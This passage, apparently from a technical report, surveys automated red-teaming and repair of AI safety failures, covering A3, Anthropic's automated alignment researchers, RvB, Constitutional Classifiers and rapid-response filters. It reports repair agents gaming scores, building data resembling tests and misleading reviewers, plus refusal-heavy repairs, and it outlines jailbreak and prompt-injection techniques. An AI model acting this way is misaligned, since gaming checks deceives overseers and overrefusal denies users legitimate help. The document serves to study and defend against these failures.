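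OpenAI's earlier models are a further reason for caution. The company had used weaker predecessors of GPT‑Red in training every main model since GPT‑5.3, but the finished GPT‑Red still broke nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT‑5.5. Training against one attacker had not prepared those models for a stronger one. GPT‑5.6 Sol could prove similarly vulnerable when OpenAI completes a successor to GPT‑Red, and a test against that successor would be more informative than the 0.05 per cent figure.

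The 0.05 per cent figure is also less relevant to the email assistant than it seems, because it covers direct injections. OpenAI reports separately on indirect injections, which reach a model through material such as web pages and tool results. Its latest model scored above 97 per cent on several of those tests, so the failure rate on them could be up to 3 per cent, 60 times the rate for direct injections. The 0.05 per cent is also a rate per attempt, so a persistent attacker would have a greater than 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding.

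OpenAI says that GPT‑5.6 kept its general abilities and that tests of false refusals showed no harm, but the announcement gives no numbers for either. Such tests could also miss other side effects. For example, OpenAI suspects that training against prompt injections led the agent to write scripts that copied outgoing email. The agent had not refused a legitimate request or obeyed a planted one, so neither the attack success rate nor the false refusal rate would have revealed the problem.

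## Letting an agent propose the retraining

In self-play, developers choose the training method before the game starts, and the models supply only the attacks and replies. A repair agent can take over some of those choices. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that builds its own training data from a single bad example, then adjusts the training settings until the target model behaves better. In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment in which agents also write the training method.

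### From one bad example to a retrained model

A3 (Automated Alignment Agent) can start from a case of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer that spiders have eight legs, then change its answer to six when the user insists. A3 uses a model to describe the failure and form a first hypothesis about what triggered it.

The agent then writes more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. It can see how often the target failed under each earlier hypothesis and how often it wrongly resisted a harmless query. For every hypothesis, A3 generates 20 harmful queries, which should trigger the failure, and 20 benign ones, which look similar but have the harmful part replaced. These examples are invented:

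| Hypothesis | Harmful query | Benign query |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives in to flat contradiction | The model says eight legs, and the user insists on six | The model says six legs, and the user insists on eight |
| The model gives in to authority | The user adds that a biology teacher said six | The user adds that a biology teacher said eight |
| The model gives in to disappointment | The user says six and complains about the model's help | The user says eight and complains about the model's help |

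The benign queries matter because a model trained only on the harmful ones could learn never to change its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent ran for ten rounds and wrote five or six hypotheses in each, producing 2,000 to 2,400 queries for each type of failure.

Next, A3 splits the material into 70 per cent for training, 20 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that the agent keeps out of training, for instance because they are more complicated than the rest. A random split would put closely related queries in both the training set and the final test.

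The separation is still weaker than it should be for held-out attacks. A3 itself writes the hypotheses and chooses which to hold out, and its agents share a log that records the choice. The hypotheses also all come from one example, so they may never include a very different trigger for the same failure.

The agent then fine-tunes the target by training a small set of added weights on good replies to the queries. To protect the target's other abilities, it mixes in the target's own earlier answers to ordinary requests. It chooses the learning rate, the share of ordinary data and the weight of each hypothesis, reads the results and tries again, 30 times in the reported tests. It aims for a failure rate below 5 per cent on harmful queries and a loss of at most 1 per cent on capability tests, with as few false positives on benign queries as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the replies, using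 a prompt that includes whether each query is harmful and what a good reply should do. This makes the job easier than judging an unlabelled attack.

### Good results on Qwen, weak ones on Llama

After retraining, Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3 per cent of the harmful queries from unseen sycophancy hypotheses, narrowly missing the 5 per cent target, and wrongly resisted 1.1 per cent of the benign ones. If a tenth of the hypotheses were held back, the final test had only 100 to 120 harmful queries, so the model failed on about six of them, and one fewer failure would have met the target. When Zhang and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put 20 examples chosen by the agent in the prompt, the failure rate was 35 per cent.

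On an existing sycophancy test, the model's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 68 to 42 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still far higher than the one measured with A3's own queries. A model retrained for political neutrality raised its score on an outside neutrality test from 45.7 to 70.4 per cent.

General ability seemed to hold up. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the score fell from 52.9 to 52.4 per cent after both repairs. But each score has a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm that the loss stayed within 1 per cent.

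Zhang and colleagues also compared A3 with a simpler method on jailbreaks that combine several tricks. The simpler method generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the 10 per cent that drew the worst replies and trained the model on corrected versions of those replies. The model still failed on 12.7 per cent of queries from unseen hypotheses and 19 per cent of the validation queries. Zhang and colleagues think A3 does better because it adapts its hypotheses to earlier results and reweights the data as it trains.

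Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair because it easily lost its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a random mix of the data with the settings they had used for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46 to 12 per cent. A3's agent avoided that by making the mix 85 per cent ordinary data and 15 per cent repair data. This protected the model's abilities, as the agent's instructions required, but sycophantic failures fell by only slightly more than 2 per cent, so the patch was hardly worth adopting. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety data to a model's general post-training instead of retraining the finished model. That may well work better, but it is a slow way to repair a product already in use.

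### Agents that write the training method

A3 changes the data and settings of a fixed training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let their agents write the whole training program. Each run tries to fix one of ten failures, such as jailbreaks or prompt injection, in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Four agents first survey the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then work on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Anthropic calls them automated alignment researchers. Each one repeats the same steps:

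1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method, covering the reasons for it, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes this text before there are any results.
3. A monitor model reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the write-up.
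4. The approved program trains the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator tests the new weights. The scores go to a shared forum, together with the code, so that the other agents can build on them.

The frozen write-up prevents an agent from changing its explanation to suit the result. Suppose an agent proposes to teach the email assistant to distinguish a user's request from an instruction in an incoming email. The score improves, but only because the assistant has stopped opening emails from strangers. If the agent wrote its explanation afterwards, it could present this as the plan. A reviewer who has the original write-up can see that the repair worked for a different reason, and may not want to keep the repair.

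Approval applies only to the exact code that the monitor read. The agent needs new approval after any edit, and the evaluator does not score unapproved code. An agent therefore can't get a harmless program approved and then run a different one. The held-out data is stored under a separate user account, with file permissions that keep the agents out.

The code monitor is a weaker protection, because it is also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share the agents' blind spots.

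### How the agents' score works

Three to five safety tests define the score for each failure. For every test, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model has closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three tests, that means multiplying them and taking the cube root. For example, a repair for prompt injection might produce these invented results:

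| Injections hidden in | Old score | New score | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Emails | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

overall score = (0.80 × 0.80 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

An ordinary average would be 0.53, which would make the repair look fairly successful even though it does nothing for emails. With the geometric mean, an agent has to improve every test to score above zero.

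However, the score is very sensitive near zero. If the email result rises from 0.60 to 0.64, the share closed is 0.10 and the overall score jumps to 0.40. The tests average about 200 examples, so this jump could come from eight more correct answers, a difference chance could explain. An agent can therefore sometimes raise its score a lot through luck, by rerunning an unchanged method.

Chen and colleagues also scored a team on a single prompt-injection test. The team's method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test and 69.4 per cent on InjecAgent, the held-out test for prompt injection. On two other tests from the usual set, it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Anyone relying on InjecAgent alone would have wrongly thought the repair was general.

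### Results on ten failures

The agents improved the score for every failure, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% |
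| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
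| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too.

They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns. Petri rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The prompt-injection repair lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 per cent of the way to a perfect 1. The deception repair lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28 per cent of the way. Yet the two repairs had closed nearly the same share of the gap on their tests. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the extra gains at the top of that ranking may have little value outside the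 tests. Chen and colleagues audited only two failures, with four methods each, and treat it as an open question whether gains on the tests carry over.

Like the attacker models, the agents tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used a published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. In the audit, the resulting repair did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

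Freedom to change the training objective did matter in one experiment. When agents working on sycophancy could use any permitted data but only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as in A3, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues then allowed one addition, training the model towards the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and the best result rose to 18.7 per cent. Agents with full freedom reached 26.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

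### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for methods to compete with the agents'. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

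Unlike the researchers, the agents could run their ideas, look at the scores and try again. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so their best result also benefits from being picked from many noisy trials. Comparing the researchers' ideas with each agent's first idea would be a better test of who has better ideas.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and humans closed 20 per cent. The first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas, good and bad. The best human idea closed about 68 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the agents' winning method in the main run. These two methods were quite similar, since both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure. On jailbreaks the agents' lead was much larger, at 67 per cent to 10.

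The agents were cheap. Each used about $4 of model calls an hour, so running five for 6.4 hours cost around $130, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher's eight hours cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues still see a role for people. They suggest that people should build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find.

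### From small models to a production model

A method that works on a small open model may not improve a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance that the weak teaching would otherwise have lost, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the gain at about half a point. Anthropic thinks its simple scoring of that trial may be partly responsible, but also says its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

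In August, Chen and colleagues had an agent work on a production model directly. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, proposed repairs for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but not most of the rest. To keep the search fast, the researchers let the agent create training data but not new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the system rejected any repair that made one of them significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

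After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best repair closed 65 per cent of the gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72 per cent. The repair used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That comparison favours the agent, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The agent also chose its best repair by its score in this audit, whereas the experiments on small models used Petri only as a separate check. Still, 65 per cent from so little data suggests that agents could at least help developers find repairs that need little data to try first.

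Two week-long runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed how strongly such a search pushes towards refusal. In the run on the smaller model, the top repair scored 48.0, but the system rejected it because the repaired model refused too many harmless requests. The best repair that passed scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Even the winning repairs in both runs barely stayed within the limit, the larger model's by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

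### What the checks missed

In the main experiments, a method also had to pass a capability gate, which tested general knowledge, grade-school maths and instruction-following. The gate rejects a method only if the new model's 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely below the old model's. Suppose the old model follows every instruction in 70 per cent of 200 prompts. Both models' intervals then extend about 6.4 points either way, so the score has to fall by about 13 points before the gate rejects the method. Chen and colleagues calculate that the gate misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

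Instruction-following got worse after all ten winning repairs. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them, including those for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the maths score by 10 points. Any one of these results could be partly due to chance, but the fall in instruction-following after every repair suggests a real effect. This would be a serious problem for the email assistant, because an assistant that has learned to ignore planted instructions may also start to ignore parts of what the user asks.

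Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. To catch a 5-point drop with the same rule, the gate would need about 1,300 prompts instead of 200.

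The agents also cheated. After each run, Chen and colleagues had models scan the full record of every method, including the agent's reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten it built training data to resemble a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a step that broke the rules. A few cases involved more than one of these. One lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the flagged methods won.

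The 2.4 per cent is a minimum, since it counts only the cheating that the scan found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the scan caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal when it plans to cheat, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The scan also took place after the run, so other agents could already have copied code from a method that it later flagged.

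In the April experiment, one agent ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer to each maths problem. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified both and concluded that people need to inspect the methods as well as the scores.

### What people still did

People decided what counted as an improvement before the agents chose their methods. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures and wrote the rules that the monitors enforced. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct, that the test added something new, and that a bad response showed the failure rather than a misunderstanding of the question. With four to six tests per failure, they may have read a thousand or more examples and as many responses.

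An agent can only improve a score that somebody has defined, which limits what it can repair, because new or rare failures often have no test. A repair agent given only scores for attack success and false refusals would have had no reason to look for the email-copying scripts at OpenAI, and might have kept the training suspected of causing them.

For the email assistant, a person would therefore have to write several different tests before the agents started. One might count resignation letters, another might plant instructions in calendar invitations, and a third might check that the assistant still sends a letter when the user really wants to resign. The frozen write-ups would help when someone later has to decide whether to use a repair. Chen and colleagues' experiment did not include that decision, because nobody had to deploy a retrained model.

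## Updating filters and rules around the model

A repair agent can also change a filter or a written rule around the model instead of its weights. Some developers have no other option. If the email assistant runs on a model rented from another company, its developer can edit the prompt, the filters and the surrounding software, but usually can't retrain the model.

Developers who control the weights may still prefer to start with filters and rules, because they are quicker to change and to undo. A filter can block too much, but it can't make the model worse at maths, as one repair in Chen and colleagues' experiment did. A reviewer can also see which words changed in a rule, whereas retraining changes a huge set of numbers that nobody can read.

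### A cycle without retraining

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a cycle in which no model's weights change. The attacker and the repair agent start each round with no memory of the last one. The repairs persist only in the target, so the attacker has to get past all the repairs made so far.

Their first target was ordinary software, a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities. Each round had four steps:

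1. The attacker probes the program for up to 30 turns and reports which file is faulty, why, and how to reproduce the attack.
2. The repair agent reads the report and the source code, finds the fault and writes a patch, with up to three more tries if the first one fails.
3. The program restarts, and a check establishes whether the attack still works and whether the program still runs.
4. The attacker starts again on the patched program.

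The defence success rate reached 80 per cent in the third round and 90 per cent in the fifth and final round. There were ten vulnerabilities, so 90 per cent means that nine were repaired.

An attack can also fail because the patch broke the program. Huang and colleagues therefore separate true defence success from fake success:

apparent success = cases where the attack fails ÷ all cases
true success = cases where the attack fails and the service still works ÷ all cases
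disruption = apparent success − true success

Huang and colleagues compared RvB with a system of cooperating repair agents that received no reports from an attacker. In that system, disruption reached 60 per cent of all test cases, so at most four of the ten vulnerabilities could have had a real repair, although the attacks might have been failing on all ten. RvB's disruption stayed at zero. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's reports, which showed the repair agent where to look and so kept it from making indiscriminate changes. RvB also used 18 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) overall. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers one small program, and a single vulnerability changes the result by 10 percentage points.

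The same thing could happen to the email assistant. A repair agent could stop the resignation letter by breaking the send function, and the attack success rate would fall to zero. A test of false refusals might miss the damage if it only covered summaries of incoming mail, because the assistant would still write them. The test has to include sending a letter and checking that it arrives.

### Writing rules against jailbreaks

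In the second task, the repair agent wrote rules for a filter in front of Qwen2-7B, a model that Huang and colleagues chose for its weak protections. The attacker worked from a list of harmful requests and had up to 30 attempts at each. GPT-4o-mini then looked for patterns in the successful jailbreaks, added general rules against them, and applied the rules to incoming prompts. To catch rules that were too broad, another model wrote three harmless requests for every harmful one, and the filter had to let them through.

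After four rounds, the share of harmful requests on which every attack failed had risen from 0 to 45 per cent, with false refusals near zero. The attacker still succeeded on the other 55 per cent, but it needed 11.1 attempts on average instead of 1.5, so the rules mostly slowed it down. This delay helps mainly if monitoring cuts attackers off after a few failures. The first round cost only about $1 and the fourth $4.31.

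The 45 per cent was measured on the filter after three updates, because each round's attacks come before that round's repair. The rules added after the fourth round blocked more of the stored attacks, but no attacker had a chance to adapt to them. Huang and colleagues also tested the final filter on four outside collections of harmful prompts. Its success rate on one rose from 96 to 99 per cent, but this is weak evidence about the new rules because the original filter already blocked nearly everything.

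### Training a filter from a written policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also begin with written rules, but use them to produce training data for a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the method, which starts with a policy, called a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For example, its chemistry rules block help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allow explanations of household ones.

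A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies to each. Other models translate and rephrase this material and combine it with known jailbreak techniques, and an attacker model adds its own attacks. Finally, the developer mixes in harmless text from contractors and trains two filters, one that checks the user's input and another that checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

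To change what the filter blocks, the developer edits the policy and runs the process again. Suppose the email assistant's filter blocks too many ordinary messages, because people's emails are full of requests. The repair agent might propose this edit:

```
  Block: text in an email that tells the assistant what to do
- Allow: newsletters and advertisements
+ Allow: newsletters, advertisements and requests meant for the user
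```

The generating model writes thousands of new harmless examples, such as a colleague asking for a file by Friday, and the developer retrains the filter on them. Nobody could review all those examples or the filter's weights, but anyone who knows the product can read the changed line in the policy and object to it, perhaps because a planted email can also pretend to address the user. The policy text is therefore the best point for human control, since one line shapes thousands of training examples and states a decision about what the product should do. A person should approve any policy edits a repair agent proposes, because an agent that could edit the policy freely would be deciding what counts as harmful.

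A filter's behaviour depends on more than the text of its policy. The generating model may misread a line, so a reviewer should also read a sample of the examples it produced. The blocking threshold is set separately, and a poor choice can ruin a filter even if its policy is sensible. Anthropic's prototype, designed to be as robust as possible against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then listed many more kinds of allowed content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. An improved filter for the same subjects refused about 1.7 per cent. Another, with a policy on chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

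The best-known results of the 2025 work come from two different filters, a prototype and a chemical-weapons filter, and people attacked only the prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused 44 per cent of traffic, which made it unusable. The chemical-weapons filter was practical, adding 23.7 per cent to computing costs. In an automated test, the model refused 95 per cent of jailbreaks with this filter and 14 per cent without it. That test could not show how well the filter would withstand people who kept adjusting their attacks.

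The human attackers also found faults outside the prototype filter that retraining it would not have fixed. Many of the most successful reports exploited the automated grader, for instance by getting the model to write very long answers that scored points through sheer volume. One apparent universal jailbreak was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the reply.

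### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways past the 2025 design. Each of its two filters saw only half of the exchange. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input filter missed it. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request. In 695,000 attempts, attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning ones that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions. Four got it to answer all eight.

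Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 under one such attack and to 32 under another. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between the two attacks is worrying, since attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

The new filter judges each reply together with the request. This requires a larger model for the whole conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses less compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger model. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a calculation on the protected model's internal activations that takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

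| Filter system | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute use. The final system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the version in the second row, which uses more compute than the 2025 design.

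The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares the 0.38 per cent from 2025 with the final system's 0.05 per cent, but its own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests. Both rates are low enough for most products, and they include any real attacks that were refused, so the false refusal rates may be even lower.

It is harder to tell how much more robust the final system is. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence that the probe improved on the plain two-stage system is weaker still, because at that system's rate they would have found only 1.7 on average.

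No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe. A determined group might find them for the final version too. The reported rates all come from Anthropic's own tests.

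A developer who can reach a model only through an API can't use the design that needs the least compute, because its probe reads the model's internal activations. They can still use the plain two-stage system, which needs only the text of the conversation.

### Retraining the filter after one attack

Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so a developer also needs a quick way to update the filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed one. When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, a model describes its strategy and writes many variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The developer then updates the defence using these variants and harmless requests. For the email assistant, the developer could turn one planted email that got through on Monday into a thousand training examples by that afternoon.

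Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using the variants, on six known types of jailbreak:

| Defence | What changes | Can a person read the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | The filter's weights | No | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns to block | Yes, with practice | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Classifier on embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) | A small classifier's weights | No | Much weaker on altered attacks |
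| Examples for the filter | The five most similar attacks, added to the filter's prompt | Yes | Loses less than text patterns on altered attacks |
| Defensive text | A passage added to each user's prompt | Yes | Gains little from more variants |

The filter, retrained with one example of each attack type, cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code, the factor was more than 15. Most of the benefit came from training on variants of each example. With a thousand variants per type, attacks succeeded about 1.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12 per cent when the filter trained only on copies of the original.

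A developer who wants readable changes therefore gets weaker protection. Text patterns can still be useful as a stopgap. The developer can block the observed attack with a pattern that a person has read, then replace the pattern with the retrained filter once that filter has passed its tests.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly with the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the filter's harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test examples. They also wrote the altered attacks themselves, so the results don't show what an attacker could do after studying the updated filter.

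Rapid response has a more basic limit, because an attack has to succeed before the developer can respond to it. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harm that builds up over many exchanges than to harm from a single reply. If a planted email only inserts an advertisement into a summary, the first case does little harm and the developer can learn from it. For the resignation letter, even one case is too many, so a required click before sending is a better safeguard than a filter that learns quickly.

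Later work supports frequent retraining, although the measured gain is small. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on only the first month of data caught 98.0 per cent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless prompts. With weekly retraining it caught 99.8 per cent, even when it learned from its own labels instead of correct ones. The 98.0 per cent figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The detector's 1 per cent false alarm rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 filter refused.

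*Rapid Poison* (2026), by Huang, Chang and colleagues (not the RvB group), reports that Anthropic has since adopted rapid response for its own safeguards. It also shows that attackers can corrupt the retrained filter by planting examples. In *Toward an Autonomous Purple Teaming Framework for Security and Safety*, Park, Kim and colleagues propose a system that would retrain its filters on newly found attacks "without human intervention". They have tested some parts of the system, but not the retraining.

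### Rules written for each request

*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025) protects models that write code by using stored attacks to check new requests, without retraining anything. Attacker models first fill a store with examples, such as disguised requests for malicious software. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and a model summarises them as rules. Another model then judges the request by those rules.

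A person can't approve these rules in advance, because they don't exist until the request arrives. People have to control the stored examples and the instructions for summarising them instead. The developer should also log the rules that led to each refusal, so that a reviewer can see why the system blocked a legitimate request.

Guo and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. The system scored 0.98 or higher on biased requests, malicious requests and prompt injections, even though the stored examples came from different categories than the test cases. A vote among three strong models scored between 0.75 and 0.90. But the harmless requests in these tests were normal programming tasks. A real product also receives harmless requests that look malicious, such as a security engineer asking how a virus spreads.

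The system did much less well at deciding whether finished code was secure. Here the rules made the models more suspicious of good code as well as bad, so Guo and colleagues added a second check. When the system suspects a flaw, it writes a test for that flaw and runs the code in a sandbox. They tried this on 140 insecure and 140 secure samples:

| Method | GPT-4o: insecure code flagged | GPT-4o: secure code flagged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: insecure code flagged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: secure code flagged |
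|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 121 | 116 | 116 | 54 |
| With rules | 129 | 120 | 123 | 62 |
| With rules and running the code | 128 | 109 | 119 | 50 |

Running the code removed 11 or 12 false alarms per model and missed only a few more flaws than the rules alone. With GPT-4o, however, the full system flagged 78 per cent of the secure samples. Its F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a filter that flags every sample.

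## Testing a patch before it is adopted

A repair agent sees the cycle's results when it writes its patch, so those results can't show how well the patch works. The developer has to test it on attacks and requests that the agent has never seen.

Take the technique that came top of the earlier ranking by harm. A planted email poses as an item on the user's to-do list, and the assistant sends a private document to a stranger. The repair agent proposes a rule in the software around the assistant, which blocks an attachment if the recipient's address came from an incoming email and not from the user. The developer can put this patch through seven tests, in this order:

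| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the original attack | Whether the patch stops the email that prompted it | Whether a reworded email still works |
| Variants of that attack | Whether the patch covers the whole technique | Whether other techniques work |
| Held-out attack classes | Whether the protection extends to techniques the repair agent never saw | What an attacker would do after studying the patch |
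| Fresh adaptive attack | Whether an attacker with a given skill and budget can get past the patch | Whether a stronger or more patient attacker could |
| Legitimate requests close to the attack | Whether the patch blocks real work that resembles the attack | Damage to unrelated work |
| General capability | Large losses in everyday work | Small losses, unless the test is very big |
| Checks on earlier patches | Whether the patch undoes an older repair | Faults that no earlier round found |

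### Replays, variants and held-out classes

Even the replay needs several runs, because the to-do emails worked in only 30 per cent of reruns before the patch. The log should also include evidence that the assistant can still send attachments, because Huang and colleagues found that a patch can stop an attack by breaking the program.

The tester should write new variants after the repair agent has finished, since the agent has probably worked from the ones used in diagnosis.

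For the third test, the developer keeps entire techniques out of the cycle. *WARD* (2026) describes an even more demanding test of the WARD filter for web-browsing agents. After training the filter over several cycles of attacks on web agents, its developers tested it on a separate collection of attacks. These had a different attacker model and method of construction, and they targeted other kinds of work, such as summarising documents and writing code.

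How well a patch should do on held-out classes depends on which attacks it is meant to stop. The attachment rule acts when the assistant tries to send a document, so it should work whatever trick the email uses. A filter that recognises only attacks disguised as to-do items may not stop other techniques, and that is acceptable as long as it doesn't make them more successful.

Held-out attacks also become a less reliable test the more they are reused. If a useless patch has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and the repair agent submits 20 such patches, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer can reduce this risk by screening candidates on one set of held-out attacks and testing the selected patch on a second, unused set.

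### How many trials are enough

If none of 300 variants works, the true success rate could still be above zero. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no attack succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If 300 test emails all rely on the same sentence, the results give little evidence about an email that uses a different one.

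False refusals need larger samples because the tester is looking for a small change in a rate that is already low. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each version needs about 2,300 requests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

With 300 requests per version, the test would detect the rise in refusals only about one time in six. Sending the same requests to both versions makes the rise easier to detect. If the patched assistant refuses everything the old one refused and some others, about 800 requests are enough.

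Repeated attacks raise a different problem. OpenAI reported that 0.05 per cent of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections worked on GPT‑5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have this chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

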